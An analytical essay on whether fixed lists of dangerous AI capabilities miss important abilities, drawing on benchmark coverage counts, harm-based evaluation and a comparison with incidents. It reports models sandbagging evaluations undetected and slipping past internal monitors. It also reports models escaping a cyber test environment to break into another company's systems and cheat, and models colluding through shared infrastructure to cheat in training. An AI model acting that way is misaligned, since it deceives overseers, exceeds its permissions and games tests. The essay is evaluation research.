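*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that could reconcile some of these results. The researchers trained models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, and the split often appeared in continuous measures too. An average over many models can therefore rise smoothly even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. Training many large models would have been too expensive, so this evidence comes from small models and from larger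 ones that the researchers partly reset and retrained. If the finding holds at full scale, an auditor can't assume that two models trained the same way have the same abilities.

Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter for safety. If an attack needs ten steps and the attacker has only one attempt, completing nine of them may do no harm. The right-hand column therefore shows the attacker's prospects, and defenders can use the left-hand column as a warning.

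But the dispute can't settle whether lists miss dangerous abilities, because both sides studied abilities that already had tests. A researcher can find a smooth measure for a skill only after someone has named it. Smooth progress in arithmetic, for example, doesn't help researchers anticipate an ability that nobody has thought to test.

Recent releases have the same limitation as evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over the company's previous best model. Anthropic was already measuring the things that improved, so the result is consistent with a stronger version of the last model. The kind of change Lun Wang has in mind might not have affected those scores.

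### What Bench-2-CoP counted

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count of what common tests cover. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU (a large collection of exam questions), BBQ (a test for social bias) and Humanity's Last Exam. The model labelled each question by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the EU's code tells companies to consider, and a question could have several labels.

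| EU category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

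Two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them, also had no questions. At first sight this fits the claim, since the categories closest to losing control of an AI system have the least coverage.

The large numbers overstate coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues also estimate that 88% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation. They got this figure by adding the labels for five related categories, mostly hallucination and bias, so a question with two of these labels counts twice. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation itself.

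The zeros are probably correct, because these benchmarks consist of written questions, which can't easily test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The accuracy check provides little evidence either way. Gemini's capability labels agreed fairly well with experts' labels on 597 of the questions (kappa 0.75), but a sample of that size would almost certainly contain few or no examples of the rarest categories.

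The choice of benchmarks therefore decided much of the result. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), by contrast, includes long software tasks because they draw on the extended reasoning that most consequential autonomous actions would require. Prandi and colleagues' selection also lacked SecureBio, a source of biology tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic were using, according to their own table. Including it would presumably have raised the 17.

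*Bench-2-CoP* also left out evaluations in which a model acts as an agent. It acknowledged that companies commissioned such tests from groups like METR, but argued that these often confidential tests weren't part of any standard public system of accountability. That is a reasonable complaint about what the public can check, but it doesn't mean nobody was testing for these abilities. Shevlane and colleagues report that ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread by themselves. That was two years before *Bench-2-CoP* appeared.

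A more basic limit on what this study can show about closed taxonomies is that it uses the EU's set of categories as its yardstick, and that set is itself a list. An ability that isn't on the list, such as identifying anonymous writers, would not appear in the table even as a zero. *Bench-2-CoP* could therefore only find listed capabilities that were untested. In one respect the study even supports using lists, since the EU's list made the empty categories visible.

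### What evaluations cover now

By late 2026, every category that was empty in *Bench-2-CoP* had at least some tests. For self-replication, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* tests models on separate parts of the process, such as copying files between machines, and combines the success rates. The combined rate is an estimate, because a model that can do each part might still fail at the whole process.

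OpenAI tests each leading model against a threshold for improving AI systems, which GPT-6 Astra did not reach. It also tests whether a model can evade oversight. When told to, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI says all its capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

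The remaining gap concerned how AI systems behave towards one another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counted nine benchmarks that primarily test this, out of 40 on agent safety. All nine run in closed environments and give the agents only limited tools, so the coverage is narrower than one might expect from nine benchmarks.

Repeating the *Bench-2-CoP* count with these tests included would produce a very different table, but it would still give no information about abilities outside the EU's categories.

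### Starting from harms

The best argument against the claim is that lists of dangers differ from lists of skills. An auditor can start with abilities, such as arithmetic or translation, and test how good the model is at each, or start with a harm and test whether the model makes it easier to cause. CSIS recommends the second approach, measuring how much closer a model moves a particular person or group to a specified harmful outcome.

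A list that starts from possible harms can cover a new ability without having a heading for it. In 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. According to CSIS, they made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. A list of skills drawn up a few years earlier might not include designing a whole genome, but any list that started from biological weapons would have a place for it.

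Thresholds can work the same way. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the highest level of cyber capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't specify a method for either, so a model that succeeded in a way no security expert had imagined would still meet the threshold.

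Harm-based tests may also be better than general ones at finding severe abilities. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, notes that a benchmark of general reasoning might not reveal dangerous biological knowledge, while a test designed for that purpose would. If so, a closed list of harms, like the first list in the table at the start of this section, could miss a smaller share of severe abilities than of harmless ones.

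There are two good replies. First, a category may be defined by its outcome, but its tests nearly always follow particular routes to that outcome. OpenAI's tests of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon rest on its hypothesis that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles. A model that removed a different obstacle might do poorly on all of these tests. Shevlane and colleagues warn that nobody can anticipate every route to an extreme risk, especially when a model can find its own creative strategies. Vanschoren accepts that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen interactions, and recommends human testers and continued monitoring after release.

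Second, somebody has to think of a harm before it can be listed. A list limited to sudden mass deaths, for example, would leave out the unmasking of dissidents. A list of harms is probably easier to complete than a list of abilities, because there are fewer broad ways to hurt people than skills a model might have. But harms also depend on how people use the model, which can change after the audit.

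Working both backwards from possible harms and forwards from a system's properties would cover more risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an engineering method that starts from a possible disaster and traces its causes, but is poorly suited to risks that arise from interactions, such as competition between companies. It also describes an approach that starts from the system's properties, including its capabilities and knowledge, and works forwards to the harm it could do. An auditor who discovers that a model can recognise a writer's style could use this second approach to ask who would want that ability and why.

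A few factors explain most differences in models' scores, which is why some people defend short lists of capabilities, but those factors can miss an unusual ability in a single model.

### Should known risks come first?

Even if lists have dangerous gaps, one could argue that auditors should first improve their tests for the dangers they already know about. The biological tests for GPT-6 Astra somewhat support this view. OpenAI is considering retiring two of them because models may be reaching the top of the scale. It retired another after discovering that some earlier versions of the model had found a label in the computer environment containing the words "single_true", which revealed that exactly one of the five answers was correct. OpenAI had meant to conceal this. Biological risk is one of the most closely watched categories, so if its tests need this much repair, tests in other categories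 probably do too.

Effort is now divided very unevenly, though. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* classed 170 of its 210 benchmarks as covering known, understood risks, and only two as aimed at wholly unforeseen ones. Slightly more work on unforeseen risks would hardly reduce the work on known ones. Their different needs also limit competition for resources. Improving a virology test takes virologists and unpublished laboratory data, while an open-ended search mainly takes computing and people willing to read the results.

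The case for focusing on known risks would be stronger if all the serious incidents so far had involved them. We can check this, at least roughly.

### A 2023 list and what happened later

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues published a list of nine dangerous capabilities, which they called non-exhaustive: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, so the list is a fair sample of what well-informed people were worried about.

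People have continued to use the list of nine capabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a category for dangerous capabilities whose definition names all of them except long-horizon planning. The wording is close enough that the definition probably derives from the earlier list, so the overlap isn't independent confirmation.

The table compares the 2023 list with the most serious incident of 2026 described in these sources and with several less serious events from 2025 and 2026.

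| Event | Closest entry on the 2023 list | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Models escaped from an OpenAI cyber evaluation and broke into another company's systems (July 2026) | Cyber-offence, self-proliferation, long-horizon planning | Clear |
| Models in training worked together to cheat (some weeks earlier) | None of the nine, but collusion appears in a separate list of behaviours | Partial |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 remarked, unprompted, that it might be in a test (2025) | Situational awareness | Clear |
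| GPT-4o fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive acts (April 2025) | Persuasion and manipulation | Partial |
| o3 worked out where photos were taken (April 2025) | None | Outside |

The most important case is the July 2026 incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The 2023 description of self-proliferation begins with a model breaking out of its local environment by exploiting a weakness in the system it runs on. Shevlane and colleagues had also warned that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could cause it to happen.

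The taxonomy was not the problem in this case, because OpenAI had a category for hacking and was in the middle of testing it. Weeks earlier, according to one timeline that CSIS cites, models accidentally given impossible tasks in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their means of communication. A longer list of categories would not have helped, because OpenAI had already seen the behaviour and underestimated it. OpenAI has since tightened its controls and now monitors all internal use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model can operate tools.

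The coordination fits the list less well, because none of the nine capabilities is about models working together. Shevlane and colleagues did include collusion among the behaviours that a separate set of tests should look for. But they described it as something a person might induce, whereas in this account nobody asked the models to coordinate.

The remark by Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a finding rather than an incident. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recalls that it came up in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which weakens the evidence from every other category.

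This record is the opposite of what we would expect if closed taxonomies systematically missed the capabilities that matter most for safety. The worst event fell within the taxonomy, and the clearest case outside it caused no reported serious harm.

### How much weight can the check bear?

The incident record supports only weak conclusions, partly because it contains few incidents. Even if there had been five independent serious incidents, all covered by the list, the true share falling outside it could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 such incidents. There were other disclosures in 2026, and Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cyber evaluations. But these incidents were similar to the July case, so they add less evidence than the same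 number of unrelated ones would.

The broad headings also make it easy to find a match. Almost any elaborate action by an AI agent involves long-horizon planning, and most serious misconduct involves some deception. A stricter check is whether a test written from the 2023 description would have revealed the ability beforehand. Such a test would probably have revealed the ability behind the July 2026 escape, because the relevant description is so specific. It would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, because testing whether a model can persuade people doesn't measure whether it flatters them unprompted.

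The list also influenced which incidents could happen. Companies test for hacking because it is on their lists, and the intrusion took place during one of those tests. A danger that nobody tests for can't cause an accident during a test, and people may not recognise that the harm it does elsewhere was caused by an AI model. If officials in some country were already using a chatbot to identify anonymous critics, the victims probably wouldn't know how they had been found.

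Shevlane and colleagues excluded two large groups of risks: models doing important work incompetently, and *structural* risks, which depend heavily on wider social, political and economic forces. They argued that tests of a model reveal little about structural risks. *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Google DeepMind's summary of the paper, therefore says that some risks "could slip through the net". Since the list was not meant to cover either group, an incident of either kind would not be a failure of the list.

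Finally, the check leaves out the miss rate for less severe abilities, which the comparison also needs. The known surprises are too selective a sample to estimate it.

A larger check could use the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which has sorted more than 1,400 incidents using existing taxonomies of risk and harm (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Sorting incidents into fixed categories could hide the cases of interest, so researchers would need to work from the original reports, without the labels. One group of readers could grade each incident's severity. A second group, who hadn't seen those grades, could decide whether the ability involved appears on the 2023 list, with "none of these" as an allowed answer. Comparing the share of "none of these" answers for severe and minor incidents would give the first direct estimate of the bias, though only for abilities whose effects somebody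 noticed and reported.
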